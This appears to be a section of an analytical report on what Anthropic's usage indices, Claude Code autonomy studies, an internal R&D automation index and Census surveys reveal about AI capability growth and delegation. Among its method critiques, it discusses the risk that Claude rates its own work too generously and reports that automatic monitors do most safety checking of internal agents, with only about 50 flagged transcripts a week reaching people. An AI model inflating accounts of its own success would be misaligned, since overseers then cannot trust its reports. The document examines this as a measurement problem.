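The first edition covered only chats from free and Pro accounts. In the third edition, Anthropic (2025) added API customers and comparisons between countries. Anthropic (2026) introduced five new measures in the fourth edition, published in January 2026. The fifth edition followed in March (Anthropic, 2026). For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling.

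| Edition | Data from | Coverage | Computing tasks, share of chats | Ten most common tasks, share of chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2024 and January 2025 | 1 million chats | 37% | 21% |
| Second | March 2025 | Chats | 40% | |
| Third | August 2025 | Chats and API | | 23% |
| Fourth | 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million chats, 1 million API records | 34% | 24% |
| Fifth | 5–12 February 2026 | Chats and API | 35% | 19% |
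| Sixth | Spring 2026 | Chats, API, Claude Code and Cowork | | |

Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. Anthropic last updated the index on 26 June 2026, so it doesn't yet cover Claude Opus 5 or any later model.

Small changes in the table mean little. For November 2025, one chapter of the fourth edition puts computing tasks at 34% of chats and 46% of API records, while another puts them at 36% and 52%. The chapters may leave out different conversations. The rise to 35% of chats in February is smaller than the difference between the two chapters.

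### What people use Claude for

Computing tasks make up about a third of chats and half of API records, although computing occupations employ about 4% of American workers. The most common task in November 2025, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of chats and 10% of API records.

The other uses vary widely, and more than 3,000 O*NET tasks appeared in the November chats. In the first edition, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data, but only 4% had three quarters or more. Physical therapists, for example, reached a quarter through research and patient education, without any hands-on treatment.

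Counting tasks is a crude way to measure how much of a job AI can do. Only two of data entry clerks' nine tasks appear in the data, but one of them is reading and entering data, which takes most of their day. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

The five measures from January 2026 add detail that task names leave out. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation to estimate:

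- complexity, mainly how long a competent professional would need for the task without AI and how long the user needed with it;
- skill, meaning the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt and the answer, and whether the user could have done the task alone;
- purpose, which is work, coursework or personal use;
- autonomy, or how far the user let Claude make decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5;
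- success, which is whether Claude completed the task.

Autonomy differs from automation. A user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole job but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

The two kinds of record look very different on these measures:

| November 2025 | Chats | API records |
|---|---|---|
| Work use | 46% | 74% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
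| Teaching and coursework tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Estimated time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success | 67% | 49% |

In a chat, the user can correct a misunderstanding and try again, while an API record ends after one answer, sometimes in the middle of a longer job. The 18-point gap in success therefore probably has little to do with model quality. If Anthropic combined the two samples, its overall success rate would fall whenever work moved from chat to the API, even if Claude did every task as well as before.

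The sixth edition also classifies what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Among work conversations, those for building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and those for an explanation used about a fifth as many. Conversations matched to higher-paid occupations also tended to use more tokens, which gives some support to using tokens as a measure of value, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as many tokens.

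### Success and speed-up by education level

In the November chats, Claude rated its own work as successful in 70% of tasks that require less than a high school education, such as answering basic questions about a product, and in 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing a plan for an analysis.

Harder tasks had larger speed-ups. Anthropic calculates the speed-up by dividing Claude's estimate of the time a person would need alone by Claude's estimate of the time the person needed with AI. Prompts that take 12 years of schooling to understand had a ninefold speed-up, and those that take 16 years had a twelvefold one. API records had higher speed-ups at every level of schooling.

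Anthropic reports that complex tasks still gain more after it discounts speed-ups by the success rate. This depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a failed attempt is worthless and the user then has to do the whole task herself. With a speed-up of s and a success rate of p, she needs on average

1/s + (1 − p)

of the time the task would take without AI. For college-level tasks this is 1/12 + 0.34 = 0.42. For high-school-level tasks, using the 70% success rate, it is 1/9 + 0.30 = 0.41. The real speed-up is then about 2.4-fold for both, and the advantage of complex tasks disappears. If users can save most of a failed attempt, Anthropic's version is closer to the truth.

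People choose what to ask Claude, and someone who expects it to fail at a difficult task may never ask it to try. The small difference in success between college-level and simple work therefore doesn't show that Claude handles college-level work nearly as well.

### Why ChatGPT's records look so different

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of its own records, used a model to label conversations. It found that only about 4% of messages from consumer accounts were about programming. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use.

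The difference probably comes mainly from who uses each product. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then, while Claude was especially popular with programmers. As Claude attracted more casual users, its mix of uses moved towards ChatGPT's, with personal use rising from 35% of chats in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026.

The two studies also classify and count usage differently. Anthropic uses O*NET, which contains only work tasks, so a home cook's question can end up under an occupation. OpenAI's categories include everyday advice. OpenAI counts messages, so a long conversation gets more weight than a short one, while Anthropic counts each chat once.

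Neither 4% nor a third is a good estimate of programming's share of all AI use, because both figures come from chat products and many programmers use models through other software. On OpenRouter, for instance, customers used even OpenAI's models mostly for programming and technology. How people access a model can affect the mix of tasks as much as which company made it.

### Do the records show better models?

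Two findings would support the benchmark trend fairly directly: new kinds of task appearing soon after a capability gain, and success rising on tasks people were already doing. The editions so far do not clearly show either.

Almost every O*NET task in the February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one, and far fewer tasks were new than in November. The share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in the data stayed at about 49%. The sample was a good opportunity to look for new tasks because it came less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5, during the coding-agent surge.

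This is weak evidence against a capability gain, because O*NET's task descriptions are broad. Fixing one line of code and restructuring an entire program can both count as modifying software. Once that task is in the data, even a huge improvement in coding won't show up as a new task. O*NET is also slow to add new kinds of work that AI creates.

The earlier rise in coverage, from 36% of occupations to 49%, is equally weak evidence of a gain. The second figure counts tasks that appeared in any edition so far, and rare tasks sometimes reach the 15-conversation threshold by luck. A task that comes up 12 times per million conversations on average has a 23% chance of reaching the threshold in one sample of a million, and a 64% chance of reaching it in at least one of four such samples. Coverage would therefore grow with each edition even if people's use of Claude didn't change.

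More specific labels show some changes. Clio also groups similar requests without using O*NET, and in those groups two kinds of API use at least doubled their share between November and February. One was sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. More capable models could explain both increases, but so could a few large customers starting new projects.

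Success on familiar tasks would be a better test, but there is little data to compare. Anthropic introduced this measure with the November data. When it discussed what had changed by February, it mentioned slightly shorter and simpler tasks but did not mention a rise in overall success. The main text of the June edition gives no success rates.

Anthropic acknowledges that even a complete series could fail to show a large improvement, because people bring harder problems to better models. Suppose programmers bring Claude 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones, and then a better model comes out. If they start bringing it more hard bugs, the share it fixes might not rise, even if it could fix more of the original 100.

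| | Success on easy bugs | Success on hard bugs | Mix of easy and hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 35% | 80 to 20 | 67% |
| New model | 85% | 50% | 50 to 50 | 67.5% |

The new model is much better at both kinds of bug, but the overall rate hardly moves. Holding the mix of bugs constant solves this problem. With the old mix of 80 to 20, the new model would succeed 78% of the time. Anthropic could do something similar by comparing tasks with the same O*NET label, estimated length and level of schooling. But its estimates of length and schooling are rough, and users may still bring harder cases within each group.

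The average value of tasks shows the opposite effect, with new users obscuring what existing users are doing. Anthropic values each chat at the hourly wage of the workers who normally do that task. By February 2026 the average had fallen from $49.30 to $47.90, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions and moved coding to the API. The fall doesn't imply that Claude had become less capable.

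In these records, the best support for benchmarks comes from people's choices between models in the same weeks. In the first edition, people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet more for coding and the older Claude 3 Opus more for creative writing, and Sonnet also scored highly on outside coding tests. Customers evidently think the stronger model is worth using on harder work. In February 2026, paying chat users chose Opus, by then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in chats and 2.8 points in the API for every extra $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task.

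### Can Claude grade its own work?

When Claude judges whether a task succeeded, it has only the transcript. It can't see whether the user ran the code, sent the email or found a mistake the next day. Claude may also miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

If these mistakes stayed constant, the measure could still show a trend. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that Claude recognises a real success, and b the chance that it passes a failure. The reported rate is then

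a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose Claude, as grader, passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures (invented numbers). A true success rate of 62% would then appear as 67%. If a new version of Claude passes 40% of failures, the reported rate rises to 71% although the work is no better. A stricter grader could hide a real improvement.

Anthropic changed the model that assigns the labels from Claude Sonnet 4 for the August 2025 data to Sonnet 4.5 for November, and says such changes usually have modest effects. But the difference in success between two successive models may also be modest. Having both graders label the same conversations would separate the effect of changing the grader from a change in success. Adding a grader from another developer would help to show whether Claude's labels overstate its own success.

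Anthropic has checked its labels against human judgement, but not thoroughly enough to settle whether they are accurate. Handa and colleagues had people review the task and collaboration labels, but still warn that the labels contain some noise. For the measures introduced in January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats. Privacy rules limited the set to chats in which users had given feedback, and people may be more likely to give feedback when an answer is very good or very bad. For the API, Anthropic used internal and synthetic data.

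Anthropic's report gives no rate of agreement between Claude and the researcher. Anthropic says the measures are "directionally accurate", meaning that they tend to rise and fall with what they measure, and warns against treating any of them as exact. During testing, answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than answers to a more elaborate one.

Outside data support some of the labels. Claude's estimates of task length correlate with the time people spent on software tasks, and the schooling needed to understand prompts is higher for occupations in which more workers have degrees. The success label, which matters most for judging progress, has no such check, although success rates fall as tasks get longer, as they do on METR's tests.

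### What changes between samples

A task's share of chats can fall while the number of chats about it grows. If total chats had tripled between November and February, chats about the ten most common tasks would have grown 2.4-fold even though their share fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic doesn't publish the totals needed to check this, so its figures can show that coding became a smaller share of chats, but not whether people did less coding in them.

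The timing of a one-week sample also affects the result. Coursework fell from 19% of chats in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. In later data, sampled continuously, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May.

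New products change what the records contain. Claude Code moved a lot of programming from chat to the API and split it into many small requests. In August 2025, users seemed to be handing over whole tasks much more often, but by November much of that rise had reversed, perhaps because Anthropic had added features such as memory and file creation. Even within one profession, the mix of tasks differs between products. In a separate Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis made up 34% of Claude sessions and 48% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

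The index also misses many business customers. The chat samples come from free and individual paid accounts, and the API sample includes only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. That leaves out usage through cloud marketplaces, which bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue. If a bank started using Claude for a new kind of work through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's revenue would rise, but the bank's tasks would not appear in the index.

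## Are people giving AI longer and more autonomous work?

A list of tasks shows what people use AI for, but not how much of the work they hand over. If models are improving as fast as benchmarks suggest, people should be giving them longer jobs and supervising them less. Testing this requires separate measures of three things that people often conflate: how long the task would take a person, how long the AI works before a person steps in, and how much people check its work.

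Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move customer records to a new database, a job that would take her five hours. The agent works for 12 minutes, asks which date format to use, and finishes in another eight. She looks at the test results but doesn't read the code. The task length is five hours, the longest run without her input is 12 minutes, and she has checked very little. A faster model would shorten the run but not the task length, and a more cautious programmer might read the code for an hour without changing either number.

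### Success on longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures task length. For its January 2026 index report, Anthropic produced a similar measure from real use by plotting success against the time a person would need, averaged for each O*NET task. Claude estimated both success and human time from the November 2025 records.

In API records, success falls from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and a straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Success falls much more slowly in chats, where the fitted line reaches 50% at about 19 hours if extended beyond the data. METR estimates the task length at which success is 50% to be 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out just after the sample was taken.

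Anthropic's two estimates of the task length at which success falls to 50% are sensitive to small grading errors, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The API line drops by roughly three percentage points an hour, so if Claude graded its own work five points too generously, the true figure would be about 2 hours instead of 3.5. In chats, a line from the average conversation (67% success at 3.1 hours) to 50% at 19 hours drops by only about one point an hour, so the same error would move the estimate by almost five hours.

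METR gives every model the same tasks and lets it work alone. Claude's users choose their own tasks, so success rates in real use also reflect their judgement of what will work, how long a task takes to explain and how much time they would save.

Chat users also break up long tasks and correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a task has five stages, Claude gets each one right 85% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Working alone, Claude succeeds at 44% of such tasks. If the user notices half of the mistakes and asks Claude to try those stages once more, the success rate rises to 64%, or to 89% if the user notices all of them. Much of the gap between 19 hours and METR's figures could therefore come from the user's help.

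API records of a single response can't include such corrections. But they don't show whether Claude can finish a long job alone either, because the customer's software may have split up the job before sending it.

The January data show that people bring Claude tasks that would take a person several hours and often get a usable result, if Claude's grading is roughly right. The data cover a single week, so they can't confirm that the time horizon is growing. Even data collected over a longer period might not show growth, because people bring harder work to better models.

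### Delegation in chats

Anthropic has a longer record of how people divide work with Claude. It calls a chat "directive" if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It counts directive chats as automation, a category that also includes feedback loops.

| Share of chats | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
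| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

More than half of the rise in the directive share up to August disappeared in the next three months, although Anthropic's models hadn't got worse, so the August figure alone was weak evidence that models were improving rapidly. Over the whole ten months, the share rose by five points. Some of that could come from the change of grader before the November sample.

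Differences between countries are also hard to explain by capability, because people everywhere use much the same models. In countries that use Claude most per person, users delegate less, bring shorter tasks and let Claude make fewer decisions. Anthropic found no significant such relation among American states. The difference between countries may reflect what people use Claude for, since personal use is more common in richer countries and coursework is more common in poorer ones.

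API customers were twice as likely as chat users to give directive instructions (64% compared with 32%), yet they left fewer decisions to Claude. In chats, requests for software development and for help with everyday life both scored about 3.5 out of 5 for autonomy, although Claude estimated that the software tasks would take a person almost twice as long as the everyday ones.

### How long agents run

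Chats are of little use for measuring how long AI works without stopping, because most answers arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead uses records from Claude Code, which let researchers follow a session from start to finish. The paper measures the length of each "turn", which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

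The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th also stayed roughly constant. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The doubling that people quote from this study therefore describes a small number of unusually ambitious sessions.

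The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, but new users could have contributed to this, since the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the new users produced as many turns as existing users but no long ones, turns of a length that had been one in a thousand would become one in two thousand. The 99.9th percentile would then fall even if existing users didn't change how they worked.

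A better model can also shorten turns by working faster. Counting actions instead of time avoids this problem, but the count would also rise if an agent split its work into smaller steps. According to sanand0's summary of *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Claude performs about 21 actions in a row without human input, up from ten six months earlier.

Software may also misclassify an agent's message as a person's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when Claude Code starts new agent sessions, its messages to them can look as if a person typed them. One long automated run would then appear as several short ones. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but the problem could grow as more people use agents to direct other agents.

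Many of Claude's pauses have little to do with its ability. According to Anthropic, when Claude stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 12% to ask for passwords or access. A more capable model would still need to ask for some of these things, because only the user has the password or knows what she wants. Run length can therefore stop growing while models keep improving.

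Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, though it warns that the two aren't directly comparable. Both figures could be right without any overhang, because METR's measures how long tasks take a person, and an agent may need only 42 minutes for a five-hour task. The smooth rise in turn length across model releases is better evidence. If people had already been using all the autonomy that models could handle, the longest turns should have jumped with each new model.

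Most figures from outside Anthropic don't measure how long agents run. Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI, for example, is a task length. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic cites data on projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share of projects showing coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The data cover more than one developer's tools, but they measure how widely agents are used, which can increase without any job getting longer.

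### How much people check

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can set it to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

People may skip more approvals as they learn to trust the agent, but those with the most sessions may also have been more willing to skip them from the start. The study covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user who averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much each of them changed.

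Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks this is because they supervise differently, watching for problems instead of approving each step. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But users don't always interrupt because they found a mistake. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough to carry on alone.

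In Anthropic's API data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. So people supervise individual steps less on complex work, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. This may be because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The figures also leave out any checking customers do later, which Anthropic can't see.

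### Anthropic's own employees

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied Anthropic, whose staff use agents about as heavily as anyone. They combined usage logs with surveys, calendars, messages and 17 interviews. Agents' total working hours passed people's in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed personally were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

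According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers calculated the ratio by assuming that each employee works 40 hours a week and adding up the running time of every agent and any further agents it started, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. An employee could reach six to one by keeping six agents busy throughout the working week or by leaving one or two running day and night. If shorter waits count, some of those agent hours are idle time.

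The ratio doesn't mean that agents did six times as much work as people, or that people handed over six sevenths of their jobs. Agent hours can grow through new work even if people keep doing everything they did before. In an earlier Anthropic study, based on data from August 2025, employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. A faster model can raise this share without being any less autonomous. Suppose an agent works for eight minutes and then waits eight minutes for an answer, so it is idle half the time. If a new model does the same work in two minutes and the person still takes eight to reply, the agent is idle 80% of the time, even though the work requires no more input. People may also take longer to reply because they are busy with other agents. One employee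 described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Waiting would matter more if leaving agents idle were expensive. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Employees can't read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long it would take, at 250 words a minute, to read one week's output:

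| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. At the study's rate of 0.75 words per token, the engineers' figure corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens. The table shows that the amount of output no longer indicates how much work people have reviewed. It doesn't show how much checking engineers should do, because much of the output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

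Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* It includes writing instructions for groups of agents, using an agent to sort other agents' requests, and having one agent review another's output. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much working time meta-work takes. The rise could mean that people are supervising agents more closely or that they are building systems that need less supervision.

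Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is the study's best evidence that agents help, and it rules out the possibility that the company had just hired more productive people. But employees may have adopted agents when they were about to start a big project, as the researchers acknowledge. Engineers also made five times as many commits (saved changes to code) as six months earlier, though a commit can be one line or a thousand. The researchers found no difference between human and AI code in several signs of later correction or deletion, which is some evidence that quality held up.

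### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the two levels most relevant here. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

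Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To calculate this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

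Claude therefore rated its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The written record may also mislead the grader. If an engineer thinks through a design on a walk and then types a short prompt, the record shows the prompt and a lot of work from Claude, but not the engineer's thinking. Having people, including the engineers who did the work, rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how often this happens.

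Choosing tasks from July could also exaggerate the rise. If Anthropic applied the July list to earlier months, it left out work employees did in February but had stopped doing by July, and it included work they began only because agents could do it.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may overstate the underlying change, because it counts only the work above a threshold. Suppose the true degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a level. An average of 2.8 would put less than 1% of the work above 4, as in February. An average of 3.7 would put about a quarter above 4 and just over 90% above 3, close to the August figures. A rise of less than one level in the average, from close direction towards supervision, would then explain the whole increase. Publishing the share at every level for every month would show whether this happened.

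The same announcement gives a rare figure on human checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors examined all of their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 a week went to people. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so AI does most of the safety checking at this scale, though engineers presumably catch ordinary mistakes in other ways.

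### Capability, trust, tools or pressure

People may delegate more because the model is better, because they trust it more, because the tools around it have improved or because their employer wants them to. A simple calculation shows why usage records have trouble telling these apart. Let p be the chance that the agent's work is correct, d the chance that a review catches a mistake, L the cost of a mistake that nobody catches, and c the cost of the review. Skipping the review makes sense if

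(1 − p) × d × L < c

Suppose the agent is right 96% of the time, a review catches 80% of mistakes, an uncaught mistake costs $100 and the review takes $2 of someone's time. The review saves $3.20 on average, so it is worth doing. Any of these changes would make her skip it:

- A new model is right 98% of the time, so a review saves only $1.60.
- After weeks without a problem she believes the agent is right 98% of the time, although it is still 96%.
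- The tool adds an undo button, which cuts the cost of a mistake to $50.
- Her manager sets a tighter deadline, so the two minutes she would spend on the review are now worth $4 to her.

In each case the log shows an automatic approval, but only the first involves a better model.

The clearest evidence that models have become more capable comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had intervened less only because of trust or pressure, and the model hadn't improved, success should have fallen. According to gentic.news, success on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Better tools could account for some of the improvement, and these employees know Claude unusually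 well.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, which is sooner than trust built through experience would develop. But employees may also be acting on what colleagues told them about the model, or on the company's expectation that they try it.

For the wider public, trust and tools explain the evidence better than model capability does. Turn length grew smoothly across model releases, and automatic approval rose with users' experience. The fall in directive chats after August 2025 coincided with new product features. Capability still matters, since few people would keep trusting an agent that regularly broke their code. But delegation can keep rising for months after a model last improved, so its growth rate is a poor measure of how fast models are improving.

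There is employer pressure to use AI at Anthropic, where one employee spoke of the "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. It's harder to say how common this is elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, distinguishes between automation organised by management and experiments started by staff. Delegation in the staff-led experiments is better evidence that people find the models useful, because nobody ordered them to use AI.

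The explanations predict different timing, which researchers could check:

| Explanation | When delegation should rise | Mistakes that reach the final work |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | At a model release, for the same users and tasks | Fewer |
| More trust | Gradually with each user's experience, whatever the model | The same or more |
| Better tools | At a product update, even for people using an older model | Depends on the tool |
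| Employer pressure | When management changes a target or rule | Probably more |

Anthropic could test this with Claude Code, since it can link a user's sessions across a release. The cleanest method would be a two-week trial in which half of the consenting users get the new model and half keep the old one. Both groups would have the same tools and wouldn't know which model they were using. A difference in interventions, run length and later repairs would then come from the model, not its reputation.

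Even in a trial like this, people who noticed that their model was stronger would soon bring it harder work. Recurring jobs partly solve this problem because the task stays nearly the same. If an accountant uses an agent to match invoices with payments every month, researchers could compare the months before and after a release by counting how often she had to step in and how many errors she found later.

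## What do surveys of firms and workers show?

Usage records cover only people who use a developer's products, so researchers need surveys to find out what share of all firms or workers use AI. The benchmark trend would gain some support if that share rose as models improved, and more if it rose faster when models improved faster.

### The Census Bureau's question

The main source for American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000 (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The Bureau surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks for a year. Only nonfarm employers are eligible.

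From September 2023, the US Census Bureau's business survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in the first survey to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% of firms said yes, according to the Economic Innovation Group. That share had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

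| Date | AI used in | Share of firms | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% | −3.26 |
| September 2024 | Producing goods or services | about 6.1% | −2.73 |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% | −2.20 |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% | −1.56 |
| October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% | −1.12 |

The value for September 2024 comes from a Federal Reserve staff note (2026), which puts the rise over the following year at 3.9 percentage points. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of firms.

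### How new wording can look like new adoption

The measured share rose more in the two months to November 2025 than in the previous two years. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the new question, so anyone who combined data from the old and new questions into one series could mistake the jump for an effect of better coding agents.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording, because firms could now count AI they used in marketing, administration or finance. The old question probably missed many of these firms, since in the European Union only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. If the wording weren't responsible, two fifths of the American firms using AI would have had to start within two months, which is hard to believe.

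Joining the series would also create a false acceleration. The log-odds rose by about 0.53 a year on the old question, but in the joined series they would appear to rise by about 1.0 a year between September 2025 (10%) and October 2026 (24.6%). This near-doubling would seem to confirm METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025.

The Census Bureau lost its only long series on business AI use when it changed the question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* mentions a Census economist who opposed the change for this reason. Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies, supported the change because so much AI use happens outside production. A statistical office can switch to a better question and still keep the trend by giving the old and new versions to random halves of its sample for a few months.

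The old question also produced a false alarm about weak demand. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, from November 2025, estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Within six months, Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen more than fivefold. The Census figures for large companies fell from around 14% to 12% during 2025, but on the new question they rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

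In October 2026 the question changed again. An executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and from 19 October the survey asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. It also gave different examples of use. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%. But among firms that gave a definite answer, "yes" rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The new name may have confused some firms, but consecutive readings also come from different panels. It is hard to tell from either "yes" figure whether adoption grew that month.

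### Why a percentage falls behind benchmark scores

The ECI has no upper limit, but an adoption rate cannot exceed 100%. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as new technologies often do, the share rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. Adoption can therefore speed up and then slow down while the ECI rises at a constant pace.

Measuring adoption in log-odds removes this effect, because a steady S-curve becomes a straight line. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 a year, a share of 4% grows by about 2 percentage points a year, a share of 50% by 12.5 points and a share of 90% by 4.5 points. At that rate, adoption by American firms would rise from its October 2026 level to pass 50% in a little over two years and reach 90% more than four years after that.

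Measured in log-odds, adoption has not sped up, even though the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024. Adoption grew by about 0.53 in the first year of the old question, 0.54 in the second and 0.4 to 0.5 a year on the new question. The last figure is a range because some sources give the new question's first reading as 17.3% and others as 18%. In percentage points, growth does seem to have accelerated, from 2.4 points in the first year of the old question to 3.9 in the second and about 8 a year on the new one.

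*Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, by Poleg, reaches the opposite conclusion using only the old question. Poleg fits two straight lines to the percentages and finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. That is close to when the ECI and METR's time horizon accelerated, but any S-curve steepens at this stage, so fitting two straight lines will produce a break somewhere. Poleg calls the date exploratory because he selected it by fitting the data. His lines bend more sharply than a steady S-curve would, so there may have been some real acceleration, which the rounded yearly figures could easily miss.

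Large firms may be an exception too. Their adoption rose from 30% to 40.7% in eight months, or about 0.7 in log-odds a year. On the old question, it rose from at most 5% in late 2023 to about 12% in September 2025, or at least 0.5 a year. The difference may indicate faster growth, but the fall in 2025 shows how noisy the readings for this group are.

The conversion to log-odds also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever do, the right scale is ln(p/(0.6 − p)). Growth on that scale is about 0.55 a year on the old question and 0.6 on the new one, so the two rates are still close.

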